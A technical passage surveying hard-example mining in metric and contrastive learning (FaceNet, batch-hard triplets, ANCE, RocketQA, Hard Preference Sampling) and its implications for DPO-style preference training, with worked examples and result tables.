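One remedy is to look for triplets that the network still gets wrong. *FaceNet* trained on 100–200 million face images of about 8 million people and found that choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the network collapse, giving every image the same embedding.

In a collapsed network, all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly $\alpha$. A triplet whose negative is closer than its positive has a loss above $\alpha$. Early in training, almost every anchor has at least one such negative, so a network trained only on the hardest negatives can lower its loss by shrinking all distances at once, which may be why it collapses.

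The *FaceNet* remedy is to choose semi-hard negatives, which lie farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin:

$$D(a,p)^2 < D(a,n)^2 < D(a,p)^2 + \alpha$$

These triplets have losses between zero and $\alpha$. Shrinking all the distances would now raise the loss, so collapse no longer pays.

The squared distances probably made the original problem worse. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so a negative very close to the anchor gets a weak push while a distant positive gets a strong pull. The gradient of a plain distance has the same size at any range. Hermans and colleagues noticed in early experiments that training with squared distances was more prone to collapse, though they made no side-by-side comparison. They used plain distances afterwards.

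*FaceNet* mined only the negatives and trained on every anchor-positive pair in the batch. Each batch held about 1,800 images, with around 40 faces per person. The paper reports that using every pair was more stable than using the hardest positive, and slightly faster at the start of training, but it again gives no side-by-side comparison.

Their test results also include a count of label errors among very hard positives, which is rarely reported. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, the network classified 99.63% of pairs correctly. It rejected 13 pairs labelled as the same person, and five of those labels were wrong.

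### The hardest example in a small batch

Hermans and colleagues kept the rule of choosing the hardest example but shrank the pool. Each batch contains $P$ random people with $K$ random images of each, and every image takes a turn as the anchor. With $x_a^i$ for image $a$ of person $i$, the batch-hard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BH}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\max\Big(0,\;\alpha + \max_{p}\, D(x_a^i, x_p^i) - \min_{j\neq i,\;n} D(x_a^i, x_n^j)\Big)$$

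The inner maximum selects the hardest positive, and the minimum selects the hardest negative. In practice, we average the terms of the sum. With 32 people and four images of each, the batch has 128 images and yields 128 triplets, whereas the traditional method would make only about 42 separate triplets from the same number of images. An alternative, batch-all, uses every valid triplet in the batch, for a total of $128 \times 3 \times 124 = 47{,}616$.

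The hardest example in such a batch is only moderately hard in the dataset as a whole. In their comparison experiments, Hermans and colleagues trained on 475 people from the MARS dataset, so each anchor had 474 other people to be confused with, 31 of them in its batch. The most similar of 31 random people is, on average, about the 15th most similar of the 474, and the most similar person overall is in the batch only 6.5% of the time.

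With about 800 images per person and only four in the batch, a particular mislabelled image appears in the same batch as a given anchor about once in 3,000 batches. A search of the whole dataset would find that image every time, until the network had learned to fit the error.

With these settings, batch-hard training mostly mines hard negatives. The hardest positive is the farthest of only three images, so on average it is farther away than 75% of that person's images. The hardest negative is the nearest of 31 strangers, so on average it is closer than about 97% of strangers.

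It also costs almost nothing extra. The network has to embed all 128 images anyway, and comparing embeddings is cheap.

### Why batch-hard won

Hermans and colleagues compared the methods on 150 held-out people, using a small network trained from scratch. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a search for a person ranks all the images of that person near the top. An asterisk marks a run that got stuck in a bad local optimum.

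| Method | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.2 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 1.0 | Soft margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random triplets | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| Offline hard mining | 16.6* | 61.4 | 32.0* | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| Batch-hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Batch-hard, non-zero losses only | 63.1 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.1 | – |
| Batch-all | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
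| Batch-all, non-zero losses only | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 | – |

Offline hard mining searches a large part of the dataset with the latest version of the network. At a margin of 0.2, it raised mAP by almost 20 points over random triplets. At 0.1 and 0.5 training got stuck, and in the other two settings it did about two points worse than random triplets. A developer could hardly have guessed that 0.2 would work when 0.1 and 0.5 failed. Offline hard mining also raised the training time from 7 hours to 20.

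Batch-hard beat random triplets by 17 to 24 points at every margin, but most of that gain didn't come from mining. Batch-all, which does no mining, recovers at least 70% of the gain in every column by making more triplets out of the same images.

Batch-hard still leads batch-all by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Hermans and colleagues suspected that triplets with zero loss were diluting the rest. If only 1% of the 47,616 triplets have a non-zero loss, averaging over all of them divides the useful gradient by 100. When they averaged over only the non-zero losses, batch-all rose to between 63.3 and 64.4. Batch-hard scored between 63.1 and 64.2 with the same averaging rule, and batch-all matched or slightly beat it at every margin.

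So batch-hard won mainly because it left out triplets whose loss was already zero. Training on the hardest triplets was not clearly better than training on all those with nonzero loss. In its ordinary form, batch-hard still leads the corrected batch-all by one or two points at the smaller margins, but with one score per setting and no error bars, that lead may be noise. Another loss from the same experiments, which replaces the hard maximum and minimum with soft versions, scored between 63.6 and 64.0.

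Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments used Adam, which largely cancels a steady change in gradient size. Averaging over active triplets may also have helped by giving a batch with 50 of them about as much influence as a batch with 500.

The soft-margin column matters most for preference learning because its loss has the same form as DPO's. In that column, batch-hard scored 65.8 and batch-all scored 61.0. The fairer comparison, which drops triplets with zero loss, is missing here because a logistic loss is never exactly zero. The natural equivalent would be to divide each batch's gradient by the total weight of its triplets instead of their number. Without that test, we can't tell how much of batch-hard's lead came from selecting hard examples.

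Hermans and colleagues warn that a flat loss curve under mining doesn't mean that learning has stopped, because mining selects new hard cases as the network learns the old ones. They suggest tracking the share of triplets that still have a nonzero loss, along with the norms of the embeddings and the distances between them. A developer mining preference pairs could track the model margins of all pairs, including those that mining leaves out.

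### When the whole dataset is the pool

Later work suggests that dataset-wide mining does not always fail. Deuser, Hausenblas and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning*, started from pretrained networks and used a contrastive loss, which compares each positive with many negatives at once. One task was to match street photographs with aerial views of cities absent from the training data.

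With random batches, the top result was correct 36.1% of the time. Keeping only the hardest half of the negatives in each random batch gave 36.3%. Filling the batches with hard negatives from the whole dataset gave 59.9%, with no sign of collapse. A small random batch may therefore avoid collapse partly because it contains few hard examples, and on a difficult task the lack of them can greatly reduce accuracy.

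These experiments changed the loss, the starting network and the task at once, so they don't isolate what prevented collapse. A pretrained start probably helps, since the hardest negatives are then more likely to be real lookalikes than images a random embedding happened to place close together. Deuser and colleagues acknowledge that some of their negatives may be false ones.

### Weighting and sampling instead of choosing the hardest

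A softer approach is to favour hard examples without relying on a single one. Yu, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Hard-Aware Point-to-Set Deep Metric for Person Re-identification*, object that batch-hard ignores the other hard images in the batch and lets a few mislabelled ones steer training. They replace the hardest positive with a weighted average over the whole set $S^+$ of positives:

$$D(a,S^+) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i\,D(a,i)}{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{D(a,i)/\tau}$$

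Negatives get weights of $e^{-D(a,i)/\tau}$, so the nearest count most. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes batch-hard, and as $\tau$ grows, the weights even out. On Market-1501, a standard pedestrian dataset, the weighting raised mAP from 67.2 with batch-hard to 69.8, averaged over two runs. Yu and colleagues also report that their loss was more robust to outliers in the training data.

They found it almost impossible to train with equal weights. This is consistent with the good results for batch-all because their method averages the distances before applying the hinge. A few very distant strangers can then push the average past the margin even though a lookalike is still too close.

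Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, use random sampling instead of weights. They want to recognise people who have changed clothes, so a hard positive is the same person in a very different outfit, and a hard negative is a different person who looks similar. Starting from a pretrained network, they average the embeddings for each person and each outfit, then draw batches at random, favouring hard cases. At their usual setting, a person with a similarity of 0.8 to the starting person is about seven times as likely to join the batch as one at 0.6.

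They compared this with random selection and with always taking the most extreme cases. The table gives the percentage of searches whose top result was correct, averaged over three runs. PRCC contains images taken under controlled conditions, while Celeb-L contains paparazzi photographs.

| Positives | Negatives | PRCC | Celeb-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| Random | Mostly hard | 72.0 | 75.3 |
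| Mostly hard | Random | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Mostly hard | Mostly hard | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Always the hardest | Always the hardest | 69.9 | 75.9 |

Always taking the hardest cases beat random selection on both datasets, but it did worse than sampling, by 3.7 points on PRCC and 0.6 on Celeb-L. The 0.6-point difference is barely larger than the variation between runs. Nir and colleagues attribute sampling's advantage to noisy hardness estimates, which can make a strict rule choose the wrong examples. Their strict rule ranked averages over many images, so one mislabelled photograph had little influence.

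Hard negatives improved results more reliably than hard positives. On their own, hard negatives added 4.9 points on PRCC and 1.0 on Celeb-L, both statistically significant. Hard positives alone added 0.3 and 1.7 points, neither significant at the 5% level. When combined with hard negatives, hard positives added 1.6 and 1.1 points over hard negatives alone.

Training on hard positives may also hurt generalisation. Deuser and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained on the easiest positives can generalise better, because this training lets images of the same class remain varied. Good answers to a prompt vary too, and a developer may not want to raise the probability of the most unusual one. Hard-pair mining usually selects both the hardest preferred and the hardest rejected responses, but the image results better support mining only the rejected responses.

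### Gradient variance and the shape of a batch

Nir and colleagues also measured gradient variance, though for a different purpose. Memory limits the number of images in a batch, and they wanted to know how to divide that number between more people and more images per person. Each person contributes $K$ images as queries and another $K$ as possible matches, so $P$ people take up $2PK$ images. Let $V_B$ be the variance between different people's average gradients, and $V_W$ the variance between images of the same person. They choose the batch that minimises

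$$\frac{V_B}{P} + \frac{V_W}{2K} \qquad \text{with } 2PK \text{ fixed,} \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{P}{K} = \frac{2V_B}{V_W}$$

This ratio was 0.31 on PRCC, which led to five people with 17 images on each side, and 5.34 on Celeb-L, which led to 21 people with four images on each side. Both shapes matched the best ones in a grid search. Using the Celeb-L shape on PRCC lowered mAP by 2.1 points, and using the PRCC shape on Celeb-L lowered it by 0.9.

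The same calculation could help a developer choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. If the only aim were to estimate one shared direction of improvement, more people would always be better under the formula, just as four prompts were better than one in the worked example. The second term offsets this because the network must also learn what each person looks like in different outfits, and images of other people don't help with that. It is less clear that each prompt similarly needs its own accurate gradient, since a developer mainly wants the model to improve on new prompts.

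Nir and colleagues estimated both quantities on mined batches and used them to choose the batch's shape. They didn't compare mined batches with random ones at the same parameters, so these measurements don't establish whether mining raises gradient variance.

### From identities to preferences

In theory, the incentive behind collapse also exists in DPO. Under the reference model, every pair has a loss of 0.693. In the earlier group of eight responses, the partly trained model had a loss of 1.54 on the hardest pair and a mean loss of 0.42, so it was worse than the reference model on the hardest pair but better on average. Mining could therefore pull the model back towards the reference model. This would undo some of the training, but it would do less damage than a collapsed embedding because the reference model still writes usable answers.

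A semi-hard rule for preference pairs would choose pairs that the model ranks correctly by a small margin. In the same group, it would skip the hardest pair and choose pairs with margins of 0.3 or 0.4. At a 10% flip rate, this reduces the chance of a wrong label from 29% to about 7%. But the rule would also discard every pair the model ranks wrongly, including correctly labelled pairs, which show the mistakes that mining is supposed to fix.

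In an image batch, every picture of another person is a valid negative, so there is a large pool to search with little extra computation. Preference learning lacks a comparable pool because an answer to a different prompt is usually irrelevant. Hard pairs for a prompt must therefore come from its own group of responses, and the model must score each of those separately.

The protection that random batches give against mislabelled examples depends on drawing new batches. If a dataset stores the same eight responses for each prompt, a mislabelled response can be the hardest in its group on every pass through the data, much as in offline mining. Sampling fresh responses from the model would avoid this. Mining within a random subset of the stored responses would also help. If each draw takes two of the four preferred responses and two of the four rejected ones, any particular preferred-rejected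 pair is available in only a quarter of the draws.

Image matching differs most from preference learning in its labels. Image datasets contain errors, and Hermans and colleagues show boxes that span two pedestrians and tracks that switch from one person to another, but someone can often check and correct an identity label. Batch-hard's record is therefore most relevant to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the final answer is correct. It is much less relevant to helpfulness or style, where the hardest pair may reflect one judge's taste.

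## Hard negatives in contrastive learning and search

In a pedestrian dataset with identity labels, nearly every negative really is a different person. Contrastive learning often has no such labels. To train an image model, a developer makes a positive by cropping or recolouring the anchor picture, and treats other pictures from the dataset as negatives. If $s^+$ is the model's similarity score for the positive and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are its scores for the negatives, the loss is

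$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}$$

With one negative, the contrastive loss is the DPO loss with similarity scores in place of implicit rewards. With many, each negative's gradient weight is its share of the softmax denominator, so the most similar negatives already count most. But the loss can only weight negatives that the developer has sampled, and nobody has checked that these are true negatives, so a "negative" for a picture of a dog may be a picture of another dog.

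### Tilting the sample towards similar negatives

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, replace uniform sampling with a distribution that favours negatives similar to the anchor:

$$q_\beta(x^-) \propto e^{\beta s(x,x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

$p$ is the ordinary data distribution, and $\beta$ sets the hardness (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO). Suppose four candidates have similarity scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. At $\beta = 0$, each has a 25% chance of being selected. At $\beta = 1$, the chances are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and at $\beta = 3$, the most similar candidate has a 95% chance. In practice, Robinson and colleagues keep the random batch and reweight its members, which takes two extra lines of code. Zou and colleagues later used a similar weighting for rejected responses in language-model training.

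The most similar negatives are the most likely to be false negatives. Suppose 10% of the images in the dataset belong to the anchor's class, and these score 2 while all others score 0. Random sampling gives 10% false negatives. At $\beta = 1$, a same-class image is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an image from another class, which raises the share of false negatives to 45%. At $\beta = 3$, the share is 98%.

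Robinson and colleagues can't identify the false negatives one by one, so they subtract an estimate of their total contribution. Let $A_\beta$ be the average of $e^{s}$ over tilted draws, $A_\beta^+$ the same average over same-class images only, and $\tau^+$ the share of the dataset in the anchor's class. Their estimate of the average over true negatives is

$$A_\beta^- = \frac{A_\beta - \tau^+ A_\beta^+}{1-\tau^+}$$

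Robinson and colleagues estimate $A_\beta^+$ from altered copies of the anchor, which certainly share its class. In the example, every true negative has $e^0 = 1$, so the correct result is 1. With no tilt, $A_0$ is 1.64 and the formula gives exactly 1. At $\beta = 1$, the average rises to 3.88 and the formula gives 3.49. The formula subtracts too little because it uses the 10% share of same-class images in the dataset, although they now make up 45% of the draws. The correction therefore gets weaker as $\beta$ rises and false negatives become more common. Robinson and colleagues add that the correction is also incomplete because altered copies only approximate the rest of the class.

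If the correction were perfect, raising $\beta$ without limit would leave only the most similar true negative, as in batch-hard triplets but chosen from the whole dataset. Robinson and colleagues prove that the loss then converges to its worst case over all ways of choosing true negatives. With unlimited negatives, the embedding that minimises this worst case places each class at a single point and spreads the classes as far apart as possible. This embedding is good for classification, so the worst case is a reasonable objective when the labels are right.

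The experiments started from SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data). The test was the accuracy of a linear classifier on the resulting embeddings. With 510 negatives per image, tilted sampling with the correction raised accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 points on the STL10 image dataset and 3 points on CIFAR100. The gains over the correction alone were 3.2 and 1.9 points, so only part of the improvement came from hardness. On CIFAR10, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives grew.

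The gains in training speed were larger. Tilted sampling with $\beta = 1$ matched SimCLR's 400-epoch performance after 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR100. Since the reweighting adds no computational overhead, fewer epochs should also mean less compute.

Raising $\beta$ further did not reliably help. But when Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the positives, accuracy rose steadily with $\beta$ until it levelled off. They suggest that false negatives make a high $\beta$ harmful without labels, since real same-class images make the correction more accurate. The labels also gave the model better positives to learn from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

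### Why a biased gradient can be worth having

False negatives explain why hard negatives might hurt, but not why they help. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, start from the loss a developer would use if compute were free, the full cross-entropy, which compares the right answer with every wrong one. Its gradient pushes down the score of each label $y$ with strength $p(y \mid x)$, the model's probability for that label. Noise contrastive estimation, their name for training with sampled negatives, pushes it down with strength $\gamma(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is among the sampled candidates and the model then picks it from them. The bias of the sampled gradient is

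$$\nabla J_{\text{full}} - \nabla J_{\text{sampled}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \big[\,p(y \mid x) - \gamma(y \mid x)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, s(x,y)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. The model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5, one incorrect label 0.4, and the other 998 a total of 0.1. The table compares the full gradient with the average gradient from a single negative. Positive numbers raise a score and negative numbers lower it.

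| Method | Correct label | Close rival | Other 998 labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cross-entropy | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Hardest negative | +0.44 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Random negative | +0.0006 | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |

Using only the hardest negative gives a slightly wrong gradient because it ignores the other 998 incorrect labels. A random negative gives almost no gradient because the model already scores the correct label above every negative except the hardest, which comes up only once in 999 draws.

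A developer could remove the bias by drawing a wrong label at random and multiplying its push in the full gradient by 999. The average would be exactly right, but 998 of the 999 possible draws would give a push of about 0.1, and the remaining one would give a push of 400. The hardest negative has a small, consistent error, but it is a far better estimate here. Summed over all the labels, its mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is about 0.005, compared with about 320 for the unbiased method.

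Bias matters more towards the end of training, when it can move the model away from the right answer. Suppose the probabilities in the example are exactly right, so that the rival is correct 40% of the time and one of the others 10% of the time. The full gradient is then zero. With the hardest negative, the updates for the top label and its rival cancel, but whenever one of the rare labels is correct, training lowers the top label's score. The model would then give the best answer too low a probability. Zhang and Stratos prove that the bias vanishes at this point if the negatives are independent random draws from the model's probabilities, but always taking the highest-scoring wrong label has no such guarantee.

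In a test of the theory on synthetic data with 1,000 labels and four negatives per example, the bias disappeared during training with hard negatives as the model approached the true distribution. When the negatives were random, the loss quickly fell to zero and the bias remained.

They also trained models to link a phrase in a text to the right entry in an encyclopaedia of a fictional world. The score is the percentage of test phrases whose correct entry appears among the model's top 64. They drew new hard negatives at random every epoch, favouring entries the model rated highly.

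| Model | Random | Hard | Half hard, half random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder (one embedding per text) | 81.80 | 84.87 | 84.16 |
| Sum-of-max (one embedding per word piece) | 87.62 | 88.68 | 89.62 |

Hard negatives helped both models, though adding random ones worked better for the stronger model. The dual encoder scored 83.08 with a modified loss that corrects for the bias, lower than with the uncorrected loss and hard negatives. So reducing bias is probably not the only reason hard negatives help.

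One of Zhang and Stratos's examples suggests another reason. The phrase was "destruction", in a passage about the destruction of a city called Mournhold. The model trained on random negatives retrieved people and places whose names appeared in the passage. The model trained with hard negatives retrieved battles and disasters, including the correct entry, "Sack of Mournhold". Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching words is enough to tell the correct entry from random negatives but not from hard ones. If so, hard examples have a more useful gradient direction than easy ones, which the earlier worked example left open.

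### Gradient size and speed in document search

Document search has far more candidates. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, trained a model to find answers to web queries among millions of passages. Their method, ANCE, comes with an argument about convergence speed. Let $g$ be an unbiased estimate of the gradient, $\eta$ the step size and $\theta^*$ the best parameters. The expected reduction in squared distance to $\theta^*$ after one step is

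$$2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[g]^\top(\theta-\theta^*) - \eta^2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2 - \eta^2\,\text{Tr}\,\text{Var}(g)$$

Because $g$ is unbiased, its average is the same however the developer samples, and only the variance in the last term changes. By a standard result, this variance is lowest when the developer selects each negative with probability proportional to the size of its gradient, then divides the gradient by that probability. In the 1,000-label example, the developer would draw the rival 80% of the time and one of the other wrong labels 20% of the time. After the division, every draw gives a push of 0.5, whereas uniform sampling gave 0.1 or 400. Negatives with almost no loss have almost no gradient, so the best distribution rarely selects them.

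ANCE draws one negative at random from the 200 passages that the model ranks highest for the query, excluding those labelled relevant, but its loss omits the division. The gradient is therefore biased, and the proof of lower variance no longer applies. Without the division, larger gradients can also mean higher variance, as they did in the earlier example. Xiong and colleagues plotted the gradient norms, which were orders of magnitude larger than with random negatives, but didn't plot the variance. Their measurements show that random negatives provide very little gradient, but not that hard negatives reduce its variance.

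The results for search are less ambiguous. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a dataset of real queries with 8.8 million passages. A query scores 100 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 50 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. Some models were first trained on negatives from BM25, a traditional keyword search method.

| Negatives | No warm-up | After BM25 warm-up |
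|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| Hardest in the batch | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| BM25 | 29.9 | – |
| BM25 and random | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| ANCE | – | 33.0 |

Mining within the batch worked well for pedestrian images but was useless here. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the batches and the 100 highest-scoring negatives for each query. A few passages drawn at random from 8.8 million almost never include a hard negative.

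ANCE finds hard negatives by searching the entire collection, so it must keep recomputing every passage's embedding as the model changes. Xiong and colleagues did this after every 10,000 batches, using as many processors as they used for training. In their document-search setup, preparing the negatives also took 72 milliseconds per batch, compared with 19 for the backward pass. Training that needs fewer updates may therefore not use less compute.

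An approximate search can find hard negatives with less computation. In the street-to-aerial matching task described earlier, Deuser and colleagues replaced each embedding with a short binary code and searched for hard negatives among the codes. Codes of 128 bits kept about three-quarters of the accuracy gain from an exact search, and codes of 1,024 bits kept about nine-tenths, so negatives evidently don't have to be the very hardest to improve accuracy.

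### When the top-ranked negatives are right answers

Searching the whole collection for hard negatives also finds false negatives, which are relevant passages that were never labelled as positives. MS MARCO averages only 1.1 labelled positives per question because annotators looked at a few passages for each. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked passages for 100 questions, leaving out those labelled as positives, and found that about 70% were in fact positives or highly relevant. For the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage explained the conversion correctly, but ordinary mining would have used it as a negative.

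To remove such passages, Qu and colleagues trained a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and the passage together. They kept a top-ranked passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder gave it a relevance score below 0.1. For the megahertz question, this left a passage about processor speeds, which shares the vocabulary but doesn't answer the question. On the same scale as before, the results were:

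| Negatives | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Random only | 33.32 |
| With unfiltered hard negatives | 26.03 |
| With filtered hard negatives | 36.38 |

Compared with random negatives, unfiltered mining lowered the score by 7.3 points and filtered mining raised it by 3.1. Random negatives did well because Qu and colleagues shared passages between processors, which gave each question thousands of negatives. Random negatives alone scored slightly higher than ANCE's 33.0, although the two studies used different pretrained models.

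The damage from unfiltered mining roughly fits the earlier calculation, in which training on a pair does more harm than good once its label is more likely wrong than right. The fit is only rough because a false negative in search isn't quite a flipped label. Both passages may answer the question equally well, in which case the right update would favor neither.

But a high rate of false negatives doesn't always ruin training. ANCE did better than random negatives on the same dataset without a filter, perhaps because drawing from the top 200 passages avoids many of the relevant ones near the very top. *Condenser* (2021) also reports gains from unfiltered hard negatives, even when an ordinary model trained on negatives mined by a better one. It notes that this contradicts the RocketQA result and suggests that the better model found better negatives. It adds that filtering with a cross-encoder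 takes thousands of times more computation than mining.

An option that needs less computation is to avoid the top of the ranking. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples negatives ranked close to the known positive. These are less likely to be false negatives than the highest-ranked ones and more informative than random ones, much like the semi-hard negatives in face recognition.

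### Hard positives and hard negatives, one at a time

These methods change only the negatives, whereas hard-pair mining also selects the hardest positive. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) varies the positives and negatives separately. Its goal is a text embedding in which a person's opinion lies close to the statements that person would endorse. Ordinary embeddings tend to place texts that share a topic and wording close together, even if they take opposite sides.

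The training triplets separate stance from wording. The anchor is an opinion, for example that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The hard positive expresses the same view in different words. The hard negative keeps most of the anchor's words but reverses its meaning, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal". A standard embedding model gave this negative a higher similarity to the anchor (0.87) than the positive (0.82). The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two similarities.

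For the comparison, Blair and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an easy positive (same view, nearly the same words) and an easy negative (opposite view, different words) for each of 2,000 anchors. They then trained the same model on each combination, in five runs of 750 triplets each. The hard test contains 875 hard triplets based on real people's opinions. The natural test uses votes from 11 online discussions to check whether the model ranks a statement that a participant liked more above one they liked less. The table gives the percentage of triplets that the model ranked correctly.

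| Training triplets | Hard test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| Easy positive, easy negative | 71.1 | 64.3 |
| Hard positive, easy negative | 74.1 | 66.0 |
| Easy positive, hard negative | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard positive, hard negative | 79.9 | 68.5 |

On the hard test, hard negatives alone added 7.8 points, hard positives alone added 3.0, and both together added 8.8. Hard positives therefore added only 1.0 point once the negatives were hard. On the natural test, the corresponding gains were 2.5, 1.7 and 4.2 points, so the combined gain equalled the sum of the separate gains. This agrees with the clothes-changing experiments in image matching, where hard negatives helped more reliably but the combination worked best.

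Hardness accounts for less of the improvement in the final row than it appears to. Easy triplets alone raised the hard-test score by 22.8 points, over 70% of the total gain. They slightly lowered the natural-test score, but all four combinations used training settings chosen for hard triplets. In a separate experiment, Blair and colleagues tuned the settings for a similar set of easy triplets and reached 67.0 on the natural test, which leaves a gap of about 1.5 points. Training on hard triplets also has an advantage on the hard test, because the test triplets come from the same rewriting procedure.

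Blair and colleagues created hard examples by rewriting text, so they knew in advance which statement should win. To test how much labeling errors would matter, they swapped the positive and negative in some of the training triplets. The hard-test score fell from 80.0 to 77.1 with 10% swapped and to 64.1 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, training had almost no effect. They chose the triplets to swap at random, whereas mining would tend to select mislabeled ones.

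They also deliberately stopped training early, after 46 updates. In every hard triplet, the statement with more shared wording is the wrong one, so a model trained for longer could learn to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. That would be a mistake in real discussions, where people who agree often use similar words.

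## Hard Preference Sampling: weighting rejected responses by reward

Robinson and colleagues favoured the negatives most similar to the anchor under their own model. Zou and colleagues adapted this idea to language models as Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), but they define hardness by the reward gap, using an outside reward model. For each prompt, HPS uses the highest-reward response as the preferred one and draws one rejected response from the rest. The preferred response stays the same throughout training, so HPS does not select hard positives.

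### Learning from a full ranking

HPS is a cut-down version of a loss for whole rankings. That loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all $n$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Number the responses from best to worst and write $u_i$ for the implicit reward of response $y_i$. The probability of the ranking is

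$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{u_k}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it has one term for each choice. With two responses, it is the DPO loss.

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the judge ranks them in that order. The first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. The two terms of the loss are 0.41 and 0.31.

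Zou and colleagues object to every term after the first. Suppose the top response is harmless, the next contains some malicious content, and the last gives illegal instructions. In the example, the first term lowers the middle response's score with a weight of 0.24, because it lost to the top response. The second term raises it with a weight of 0.27, because it beat the last one. Overall, training nudges the model towards a harmful answer. HPS therefore keeps only the first term:

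$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}} = -\log \frac{e^{u_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{u_i}}$$

This is the contrastive loss again, with the top response as the positive and all the others as negatives. The objection is convincing for safety data, where every response below the top may be unacceptable, but weaker for ordinary questions, where the second-best answer may be good and HPS would still train the model against it.

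The softmax in this loss already gives the most weight to the rejected responses that the model scores highest, so Zou and colleagues aren't quite right when they also complain that the loss treats all rejected responses equally. But the loss doesn't use their rewards, which HPS adds to the weighting.

### Drawing the rejected response

If $R_i$ is the reward model's score for response $y_i$, HPS draws the rejected response with probability

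$$q(y_i) = \frac{e^{\gamma R_i}}{\sum_{k=2}^{n} e^{\gamma R_k}}, \qquad i = 2,\dots,n$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours high rewards. For three rejected responses with invented rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Reward | $\gamma = -5$ | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (hardest) | 2.6% | 33.3% | 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 33.3% | 17.8% |
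| 0.1 (easiest) | 85.8% | 33.3% | 2.4% |

Zou and colleagues define the method with $\gamma > 1$, which always favours hard responses. In their experiments, however, $\gamma$ rises from −5 to 5 during training, changing after every 20% of the run, so sampling favours the easiest rejected responses early on and the hardest only later. If the five stages use −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5, the hardest response in the table receives 38% of all draws and the easiest 39%, so the method as tested trains on easy pairs about as much as on hard ones.

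How strongly the sampling favors hard responses also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the three rewards were 8, 5 and 1, a $\gamma$ of 5 would select the hardest response almost every time. The same $\gamma$ schedule could therefore favor hard responses slightly with one reward model and select almost nothing but the hardest with another.

Because the rewards never change, a developer can compute them once before training, which avoids the repeated scoring that made hard-pair mining compute-intensive in the worked example. But HPS doesn't account for whether the model has already learned to reject a particular response, so it keeps drawing high-reward responses even after their model margins have become large.

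The formulas are ambiguous about the loss for the drawn pair. Let $N = n-1$ be the number of rejected responses and $m$ the model margin between the top response and the drawn one. If the drawn response stands in for all $N$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m - \log N)$$

With 100 responses, $\log N$ is 4.6. A tied pair then has a gradient weight of 0.99 instead of DPO's 0.5, and the weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the margin reaches 4.6. But Zou and colleagues also give a version with explicit reward weights that add up to one, where the $N$ cancels and leaves the ordinary DPO loss on the drawn pair. Their proofs use the $\log N$ version, but they don't make clear which version they trained with. This matters for their results because the $\log N$ version would push margins up harder than DPO even on identical pairs.

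### The limit of large $\gamma$

As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, HPS draws only the rejected response with the highest reward. Zou and colleagues state that the loss then converges to its worst case over all ways of choosing rejected responses, as Robinson and colleagues proved for images.

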